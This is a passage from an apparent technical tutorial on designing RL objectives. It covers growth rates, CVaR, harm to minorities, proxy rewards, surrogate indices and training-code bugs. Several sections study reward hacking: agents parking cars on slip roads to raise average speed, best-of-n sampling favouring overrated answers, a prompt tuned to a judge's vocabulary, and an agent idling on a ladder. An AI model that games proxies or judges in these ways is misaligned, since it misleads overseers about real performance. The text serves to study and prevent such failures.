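where m is the expected return on shares, i is the safe interest rate and σ² is the variance of the return. The number a measures aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with a = 1, which is logarithmic utility. The coin game follows the same pattern: a player with a = 2 stakes about an eighth, and one with a = 0.5 stakes half. Growth maximisation therefore assigns everyone the same attitude to risk. Toda's main complaint is that the theory makes few predictions that anyone could test, for instance about people who earn and spend along the way.

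The dispute reached *Nature Physics* in 2020 with a comment by three economists, *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020), and a reply by Peters (2020). In a supplement to their comment, the economists deny that expected utility theory assumes anything about averages over time. The theory ranks gambles, including those a person takes only once, and does not require anyone to receive the expected value.

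They also give an example where the growth rate is a bad guide because it describes the long run and there are only three rounds. A person starts with $10,000. Under plan A, wealth shrinks to a thousandth in every round, which leaves less than a cent. Under plan B, wealth rises tenfold in each round, except that with a chance of 1 in 10,000 it is divided by 10^200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, plan B ends with $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because the logarithm gives enormous weight to a disaster that is very unlikely to happen in three rounds.

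Peters and Adamou (2018, last revised September 2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, prove that the two approaches coincide when the utility function is the transformation that makes changes in wealth ergodic. Utility is then wealth itself if wealth grows by addition, and the logarithm of wealth if it grows by multiplication. On their account, a person's circumstances determine the utility function. They therefore make the testable prediction that people should become more cautious when their wealth starts to grow by multiplication instead of addition.

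Laboratory evidence for this is disputed. In one experiment, players made 312 choices with additive changes in wealth and 312 with multiplicative ones. Doctor and colleagues object that the payment depended on only ten randomly chosen rounds per condition, so players could not know what their choices would lead to. Multiplicative changes are also harder to work out, which alone could make people more cautious. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) maintain that recent experiments distinguish between the theories and favour theirs in at least one setting.

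How people behave in a laboratory doesn't settle what a machine should maximise on someone's behalf. Both sides would let a designer use E[log W] when the owner reinvests winnings for a long time and wants a good typical result. The economists are right that a more cautious or more daring owner need not use it, and Peters and Adamou are right that expected wealth is a poor default when results compound. A designer could show the owner the table of stakes and ask which row looks best.

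### When the plain mean is right

Sometimes the mean over runs is money that somebody receives. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, recalls Kelly's example of a gambler who gets a dollar a week to bet on horses and doesn't reinvest the winnings. The winnings therefore add up from week to week, and the best strategy is to maximise the plain mean.

Pooling has a similar effect. Suppose several players each stake everything on their own coin and share the total equally after every toss. In typical runs, two players still lose about 0.2% a toss, but three gain about 1.6% and ten gain about 4%. As the group grows, typical growth approaches the mean growth of 5%. Sharing only after the hundredth toss helps much less, because a group of 100 is very unlikely to include anyone with 71 heads.

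The coins must also be independent. If all the players bet on the same coin, they win and lose together, and sharing changes nothing.

### The mean against the bad tail

Rare, large losses are another reason, besides compounding, to look beyond the mean. Suppose a firm earns 100 every year under policy A, while under policy B it earns 130 in 95% of years and loses 400 in the other 5%. B has both the higher mean, 0.95 × 130 − 0.05 × 400 = 103.5, and the higher median, 130. The median showed the danger in the coin game, but it doesn't here because B's losses occur in too few years to affect it.

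Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst outcomes. At a level of 5%, it averages the worst 5%, which gives 100 for A and −400 for B. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, use a general formula:

CVaR at level α = the highest value, over all numbers η, of η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α

Here X is the outcome and η is a trial cutoff. For policy B at 5%, a cutoff of 130 gives 130 − (0.05 × 530)/0.05 = −400, and no other cutoff gives a higher value.

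The formula is safer than averaging everything at or below the cutoff, which gives the wrong result when many outcomes are equal. At a level of 10%, B's cutoff is 130, and the average of all outcomes up to 130 is B's overall mean, 103.5. The formula correctly takes half of the worst tenth from the bad years and half from the good ones, which gives −135.

For any level α of at least 5%, B's CVaR is 130 − 26.5/α. This exceeds 100 only when α is above 88%, so A is better by almost any measure that focuses on bad years. If the firm scores each policy by a weighted average of its mean and its 5% CVaR, a weight of 0.7% on the CVaR is enough to put A first.

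Whether B is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. In about 83% of years, a company that runs B at 1,000 independent sites earns more than it would under A. With 10,000 sites, that rises to about 99.9%. A firm with one site and 300 in the bank goes bankrupt in the first bad year. But if a recession causes the bad years, all the company's sites lose 400 at the same time, and it is in the same position as the small firm.

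The designers also have to choose how long a period to measure. Over three independent years, B's worst 5% of totals average −218, compared with 300 for A. If bad years always come in threes, so that 5% of three-year periods are bad throughout, B's average falls to −1,200. B's single-year CVaR is −400 whether or not the bad years cluster. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) present a method that minimises the tail of single-period costs in the long run, and point out that this objective doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. The objective suits an operator who wants few costly days, but not an owner whose savings must last through several in a row.

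Applying CVaR separately at every step and adding the results has the opposite fault. For three independent years, it gives −1,200, the total if all three years are bad. The chance of that is 1 in 8,000. Muni and colleagues note that step-by-step measures like this often make agents too cautious.

The tail of a total is harder to optimise because the best action can depend on earlier luck. Suppose the cutoff for two years is 200. Earning 130 in the first year reduces the shortfall to 70. If the agent earns another 130 in the second year, only 70 of it counts, because money above the cutoff doesn't improve the tail. The agent's state must therefore include its past earnings, as with other utility functions of the whole return. An older method gave the agent no reward until the end. Muni and colleagues reward each reduction in the shortfall when it happens, 130 and then 70 in this example,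 and prove that their method still finds the right policy.

Rare disasters also provide little training data. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 years on average, a simulation of 1,000 years has a 37% chance of containing none. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which estimates the far tail from less extreme losses. This works only if moderate losses resemble the disaster on a smaller scale. Policy B has no moderate losses, so any warning would have to come from somebody who knows the business.

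### Averages over people

Muni and colleagues mention a treatment plan that improves average outcomes but sometimes makes a minority of patients sicker. Averages over runs and over time can fail to show this harm because they don't distinguish between people.

Suppose the workshop's haulier trains an agent to plan delivery routes for 900 customers in town and 100 in villages. The agent moves vans from the villages to the town. The haulier's yearly profit per customer rises from 10 to 12 in town and from 2 to 5 in the villages, where it now spends less on fuel. A customer's benefit is what the service is worth to them minus its price.

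| Summary | Before | After | Reveals the villagers' loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 9,200 | 11,300 | no |
| Mean benefit per customer | 8 | 8.3 | no |
| Median benefit | 8 | 9 | no |
| Mean benefit in town | 8 | 9 | no |
| Mean benefit in the villages | 8 | 2 | yes |
| Plain average of the two group means | 8 | 5.5 | yes |
| Mean benefit of the worst-off tenth | 8 | 2 | yes |

Under the agent's plan, the 900 customers in town gain 1 each and the 100 villagers lose 6 each, so total benefit rises by 300. Adding customers' benefits to the reward would therefore not change the plan. The weighted total falls only if a villager's benefit counts more than 1.5 times as much as a town customer's. The designers can choose such a weight, or set a minimum level of service for each group, but they should ask the stakeholders first.

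The mean of the worst-off tenth is CVaR applied to customers instead of years. It needs no list of groups, which helps when nobody knows in advance who might lose. But it would miss villagers whose benefit fell from 15 to 9, because they would then be no worse off than people in town. Comparing each customer's benefit before and after the change would catch this loss, as well as losses within a group whose average stays the same.

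These comparisons should include customers who leave. If all 100 villagers cancel the service, the mean benefit in a survey of the remaining customers rises from 8 to 9, and the row for the villages disappears.

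## Choosing proxies for outcomes that cannot be measured in time

Nobody knows the workshop's three-year profit until three years have passed, but an agent needs feedback much sooner. Suppose customers also pay months late, so the designers give a reward of 1 for every finished order. Small orders then earn a reward of 0.2 a day and large orders 0.1, so the agent learns to take small ones. It finishes about twice as many orders as the most profitable plan would, but makes about half the profit.

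In the workshop's records, the count of finished orders could have looked like a good proxy for income. If the owner always took equal numbers of both sizes, months would have differed mainly in how long the bench stood idle, and a month with twice as many finished orders would have brought in about twice the income. That link would have held only while nobody chose orders to raise the count. Operators of online products run the same risk when they reward clicks.

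### Picking the best score from many

A proxy can also mislead when its only flaw is random noise. Suppose the designers train 100 policies and test each for a month. Each policy's score is its true value plus luck, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Figures are in standard deviations of the true value, measured from the average policy.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy scores about 3.5. On average, half of a score's distance from the mean is luck, so the winner's true value is about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the best of the 100 policies.

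In general, the winner's true value is 2.51 times the correlation between score and true value. That correlation is 0.71 here. Testing every policy for four months instead of one raises the correlation to 0.89 and the winner's true value to 2.2. Another option, which requires less testing, is to retest only the winner, because its second score has no upward bias.

With noise of this kind, choosing from more policies still helps. The top scorer among 10,000 policies scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7, so the gap between score and value grows, but the chosen policy is better. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If each policy has a 1% chance of benefiting from a software fault that adds 20 to its score, the top scorer among 100 has a 63% chance of being one of those policies, in which case it is worth only about 0.2.

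In both cases the errors exist before anyone selects, and selection picks them out. The count of orders instead fails because the agent moves the workshop into a state that the records don't cover. The old correlation no longer holds there, so more accurate counting would not have helped.

### Is any proxy safe to maximise without limit?

Researchers speak of reward hacking when a policy scores well on a proxy and badly on the reward its designers really care about, which they call the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when this is possible at all. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

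J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true return. An improvement on the proxy may leave the true return unchanged.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out details can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (3).

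Almost no proxies are unhackable once the robot can act at random. For example, consider the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

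Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each situation, so each reward defines one direction of steepest increase in the space of visit frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in those frequencies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

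The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy or nearly free of randomness. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but most learning algorithms adjust probabilities continuously, so they aren't limited to such a list.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It covers policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't come across a policy that solves climate change. Training on a hackable proxy can therefore still produce a good policy. But the theorem means that designers can't rely on the proxy alone, so they have to limit either the policies the agent may use or how hard it optimises.

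### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe how designers choose a proxy. Designers have some ordinary behaviour in mind, the base policy, and pick a measure that correlates with success under that behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

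In one of their tests, an agent controls a few self-driving cars on a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means less commuting time. The trained agent parks its cars on the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

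A high correlation under the base policy doesn't prevent this kind of failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model has five possible answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
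| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two scores is high, at 0.93, because the proxy is badly wrong only about rare answers. In a method called best-of-n, the system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

| Draws | Mean proxy score | Mean true score | True score guaranteed by the theorem below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
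| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | none |

The true score peaks at eight draws. By 100 draws it has fallen below its starting value, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

Their theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. To calculate it, square each situation-action pair's share of visits under the new policy, divide by its share under the base policy, add up the results and subtract 1. If a pair that made up 1% of visits now makes up 10%, χ² is about 0.8. If it makes up 50%, χ² is about 24. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing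 everything the new policy does.

The remedy is for the agent to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty derived from the formula, σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ², rather than the proxy return alone. In the five-answer example, the guaranteed true score is highest at nine or ten draws, close to the actual peak at eight.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for traffic and blood glucose. Higher rewards are better.

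| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, but it can't make up for what a proxy omits. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage caused by restrictions, and in that environment the penalised agent still performed far worse than one trained on the true reward.

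Chatbot developers usually penalise a different quantity, the change in the probability of each action. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties have much the same effect. Over many steps their effects may differ, because small changes add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every step, yet the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In this environment, penalising changes in action probabilities gave results no better than the base policy's.

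Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward. This makes the method look better, because designers who need a proxy can't choose the strength that way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and propose training against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and a given correlation. This gives a tighter limit, which raises the guaranteed score at eight draws in the five-answer example from 0.61 to 0.65.

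In their experiments, this method achieved higher worst-case reward than the earlier penalty and remained competitive on true reward. But it still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. They also found that agents trained with the original penalty still entered situations the base policy never visits, where the theory offers no protection. This happened partly because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training.

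### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers generated small environments at random, made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

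Their explanation is geometric. The visit frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that increases the true reward fastest, the true reward also rises at first. When training reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face. Training with a lower discount factor made the fall in true reward less severe.

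The stopping rule uses the proxy's gain per unit of change in visit frequencies, which shrinks as training proceeds. If the designers believe the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, they stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the gain falls below half its highest possible value.

The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Since four cases in five showed no fall, the rule often stopped training that would have helped further. It suits tasks where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and designers who can't measure the outcome have little basis for estimating that angle.

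### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise a language model against a proxy by training its weights, selecting among its answers, or revising its prompt. Wahi compares all three in the five-answer example, using simple mathematical models of training and prompting.

With the proxy shown earlier, training raised the true score to about 0.67, but the score fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. With selection, it peaked at 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. With prompting, it ended at 0.60, because the stand-in for prompts could shift the answers only a limited amount.

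This doesn't make prompts safe. Wahi's second proxy gives 0.9 to answer a, which is worthless but is also the most common answer. With this proxy, all three methods lowered the true score, and prompting reduced it to 0.04 while raising the proxy score to 0.87. The second proxy has a correlation of −0.43 with the true score under the unmodified model, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it a proxy. Checking a sample of ordinary answers would have exposed the problem, but the first proxy would have passed that check.

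Wahi also shows that distance from the original model doesn't determine how much damage an optimiser can do. A model can move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or move slightly towards an answer that the proxy overrates. When the optimiser edits a prompt, limiting the number of edits doesn't even limit the distance, because changing one line can change behaviour greatly. In one real system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an automatic judge preferred. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

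The comparison is a framework with a worked illustration, not an experiment on language models, so it doesn't show which method is riskiest in practice. It builds on a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which traces reward hacking to compressing many-sided goals into one score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score.

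*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives how much less true reward a model achieves when it is trained on a proxy instead of the true reward, with the usual penalty for departing from the original model. This shortfall grows as the proxy's errors grow and as the penalty weakens. Under mild assumptions, averaging n separately trained proxies shrinks it roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the proxies, but not errors they share, such as overrating long answers.

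They also give a way to predict the result before training. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the gain in true reward after ideal training is

Cov(true reward, w), with w = e^(proxy/λ) divided by its mean

where the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Designers can have experts score a sample of current answers and estimate the gain from that. The weakness is again rare answers. In Wahi's example, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of not containing answer e, the one that ruins the result.

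### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Many proxies are steps on the way to a goal. A workshop has to receive orders before it can finish them, and quotes bring in orders, so the designers of the workshop's agent might reward it for each quote it writes. The agent can then earn more reward by writing more quotes, even if the workshop finishes no more orders.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding means as if they were ends, even slightly, can ruin a policy. In its example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to an intermediate state, where it earns −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

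With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 per step.

The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the payment of 20 is only one step away. Measured relative to the common state, its value is 18.6 and the goal's is 19.8. Suppose the designers' reward function mixes some of this value into the reward:

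proxy = (1 − β) · reward + β · value

| Share of value, β | Proxy reward in the intermediate state | Proxy reward at the goal | What the best policy does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | moves on | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 19.99 | moves on | 0.19 |
| 7% | 0.37 | 19.99 | stays | −1 |
| 100% | 18.6 | 19.8 | stays | −1 |

The switch comes at about 6%. At 7%, the proxy reward for the goal is still more than fifty times that for the intermediate state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once every 100 steps. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value above zero, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

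An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can return often to some state that has high value and gives a reward well below average. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, and finishing the level ends the game. One agent with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely.

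Learned rewards are prone to this because people's choices reflect what they expect later. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may want to be healthy. A common method infers rewards from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, and assumes people compare only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each piece is a single step and people also count the value of the state where it ends, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the example, an agent trained with this value function as its reward stays in the intermediate state for nearly any M above 1 when ε is small.

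Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But the same problem can arise under ordinary conditions. Designers who want to reward progress can avoid it by rewarding changes in value instead of value itself. The agent then receives a reward for entering the intermediate state, an equal penalty for leaving it for a worse one, and only the true reward of −1 for staying there.

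### When a short-term measure can replace the final outcome

Designers who can't wait for the outcome may have only such intermediate steps to measure. Medical researchers, who have long faced this problem, call an early measurement that replaces a later outcome a surrogate. For a surrogate to be sound, the treatment must affect the final outcome only through it. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received must not help us predict the outcome any better.

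A proxy can predict an outcome and still be a bad guide to how a treatment affects that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. They suppressed the irregular beats, but they also affected the heart in other ways.

The same can happen in the workshop. Suppose 60% of customers who receive their order on time come back, compared with 40% of those whose order is late. The agent can rush the work, which raises the share of punctual orders from 80% to 95%. Judging by punctuality, the owner would expect the share of returning customers to rise from 56% to 59%. But if rushing also lowers the quality of the work, and this reduces every customer's chance of returning by 10 percentage points, the share falls to 49%.

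Adding a second measure, such as complaints about quality, could correct the forecast. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang do this systematically with what they call a surrogate index. They use older data with both early and final outcomes to learn how to predict the final outcome from several early ones. They then compare the predicted outcomes of the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. In a job-training experiment in California, employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years.

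Besides fitting the old data well, the index must use early outcomes that together capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome, and their relation to the final outcome must be the same in the new setting as in the old one. Hidden causes that affect both the early and final outcomes can also bias the index. For example, if loyal customers order early, which makes punctual delivery easier, and would come back even after a late delivery, the old data exaggerate how much punctuality encourages customers to return.

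The designers can test the index directly on past experiments whose final results are known. They calculate the effects the index would have predicted at the time and compare them with the real ones. Comparing effects across many experiments is more informative than correlating the index with the outcome across customers, because it tests whether actions that change the index also change the outcome. The experiments need to be large, though. If chance puts more loyal customers in one group, both the index and the outcome will be higher there, and the index will seem to work even if the change being tested had no effect.

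Passing this test supports the index only for actions like those in the past experiments. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for whatever raises the index most and may find an action that nobody has tried. The designers could limit the agent to the kinds of actions already tested or keep running long experiments on the policies it finds.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

In practice, many designers adjust the reward until training seems to work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. The designers of all the published driving rewards in an earlier survey had also used it. A reward found this way can depend on the algorithm and settings the designer happened to use.

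To measure this, they used a task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. At each step it also has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must drink before it can eat. The outcome measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such functions and scored each function by the outcome measure, summed over all of training and averaged over ten runs. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

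They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. They used 107 expert-written reward functions for the three algorithms based on neural networks and for the comparisons with Q-learning.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
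| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, four other pairs | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ties aside, a reward function that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 53% chance of beating it at 0.8. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since ten runs give a rough average. Ranking the functions twice with identical settings would show how much. But noise doesn't explain the extreme cases, which the researchers repeated 1,000 times. One reward function scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. Designers who change the discount factor should therefore compare their candidate reward functions again.

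Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning work on the task for an hour. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those who produced the best agents received a bonus. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, but 97% added rewards or penalties of their own.

The final reward functions of 53% of the experts did not encode the task. In at least one layout of food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse than the best policy under the simple reward. Most of these functions worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

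The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a function they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert's rejected function scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN, while the final choice scored about 1,000. The test used standard settings instead of the experts' own, so it shows that their choices transferred poorly, but not that they chose badly for the algorithm they were using.

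The experts' remarks help explain the invalid rewards. Most (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number sounds reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

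## Checking that the algorithm optimises the objective as written

A designer can choose the right rewards and discount factor and still train the wrong policy, because the training code may change the objective. Programmers usually make such changes to speed up or stabilise learning, and the program runs without errors even when the changes make the policy worse. The resulting loss is part of the optimisation gap, because the objective as written is fine, but more training doesn't reduce it.

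### Clipped rewards

Reward clipping replaces every reward above a cap with the cap. DeepMind's early Atari programs turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1, so that the same settings worked for games with very different scores. In the workshop, a cap of 1 has the same effect as rewarding the count of finished orders, which puts small orders first on average reward. The discounted returns become

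small orders only: γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

large orders only: γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

The second is the first multiplied by γ⁵/(1 + γ⁵), which is less than one half for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Small orders are therefore also better throughout that range.

A higher cap may not help. With a cap of 10, small and large orders both earn 1 a day on average, and any discounting ranks small orders first. With a cap of 12, large orders rank first only if γ is above 0.935, compared with 0.803 without a cap.

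A chart of clipped rewards would hide the mistake, because over three years small orders would score 219 and the owner's best plan only 110. Dividing every reward by 20 also keeps the numbers small, but without changing the ranking.

### Time limits that look like endings

Simulators often restart after a fixed number of steps so that the agent practises from the beginning many times. The default limit for commonly used simulated robots is 1,000 steps. The code has to distinguish such a restart from a real ending.

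Q-learning and many other algorithms estimate the value of each state or action partly from the estimated value of the next state, or use 0 in its place if the task has actually ended. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the common mistake of using 0 when a run stops only because it reached the time limit. The agent then learns that no more rewards are available after that point.

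Suppose the workshop's simulator restarts every 100 days, and the agent can close for 30 days to install the machine that raises the price of a large order from 20 to 25. In those 100 days, the agent earns 200 from ten large orders without the machine, but only 175 from seven with it, because 70 working days remain. If the code treats the restart as the end of the task, the agent rejects the machine at every discount factor, because the machine takes 150 days to break even. If the code uses the estimated value of the last state instead, the agent can learn at γ = 0.999 that the machine is worth installing.

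This remedy only works if the runs contain the rewards that matter. When the simulator restarts every eight days with a free bench, the agent never receives the reward for a large order, so it cannot learn to account for it. Another mistake is to treat the first state after a restart as if it followed from the last state before it. The agent would then learn that half-finished orders sometimes vanish from the bench.

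*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from handling time limits correctly. The gains were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose runs often reach the limit. Unlike these time limits, a robot's fall is a real ending in many of the tasks. The end of the owner's three years is also a real ending if the workshop then closes.

### The missing discount term

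Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, try to change the policy's parameters θ along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For a discounted objective, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ψ₀Q₀ + γψ₁Q₁ + γ²ψ₂Q₂ + …]

Here ψₜ is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely, and Qₜ is the discounted return from that action onwards. The discounting inside Qₜ reduces the weight of rewards that arrive long after the action. The discount factor γᵗ in front of each term also reduces the weight of decisions that come late in the episode.

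Most policy-gradient code leaves out γᵗ. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular library, including PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic. All eight omit γᵗ, and only one of the papers that introduced them points this out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the formula without γᵗ for the gradient of the discounted objective.

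Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two decisions and earns 1 only if it chooses "yes" both times. Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" at the first and second decision. The discounted return is γpq, so its exact gradient is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Without the outer factor, the component for q becomes p.

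Now raise p from 25% to 75%, raise q from 25% to 75%, lower p back to 25% and lower q back to 25%. The policy is the same as at the start, so if the credits were the slopes of some function, the gains and losses along the way would cancel out. Instead they add up to

0.125γ + 0.375 − 0.375γ − 0.125 = (1 − γ)/4

which is above zero for every γ below 1. No function can be higher than itself at the same point.

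In a second example, the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it must favour the same action at every step. Always choosing action A gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing B gives −1, 2 and −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the discounted objective favours A. The undiscounted total also favours A. But the shortened update gives the second step the same weight as the first. A's reward is 2 higher than B's on the first step and 4 lower on the second, so the update pushes the agent towards B.

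In this example, any γ above 0.01 would avoid the problem, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher when the task is long enough. The example is less contrived than it looks, because an agent has to share parameters between situations when it can't tell them apart or when it uses a neural network. The proof covers the plain update, but not everything that algorithms like PPO add to it.

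### What restoring the factor does

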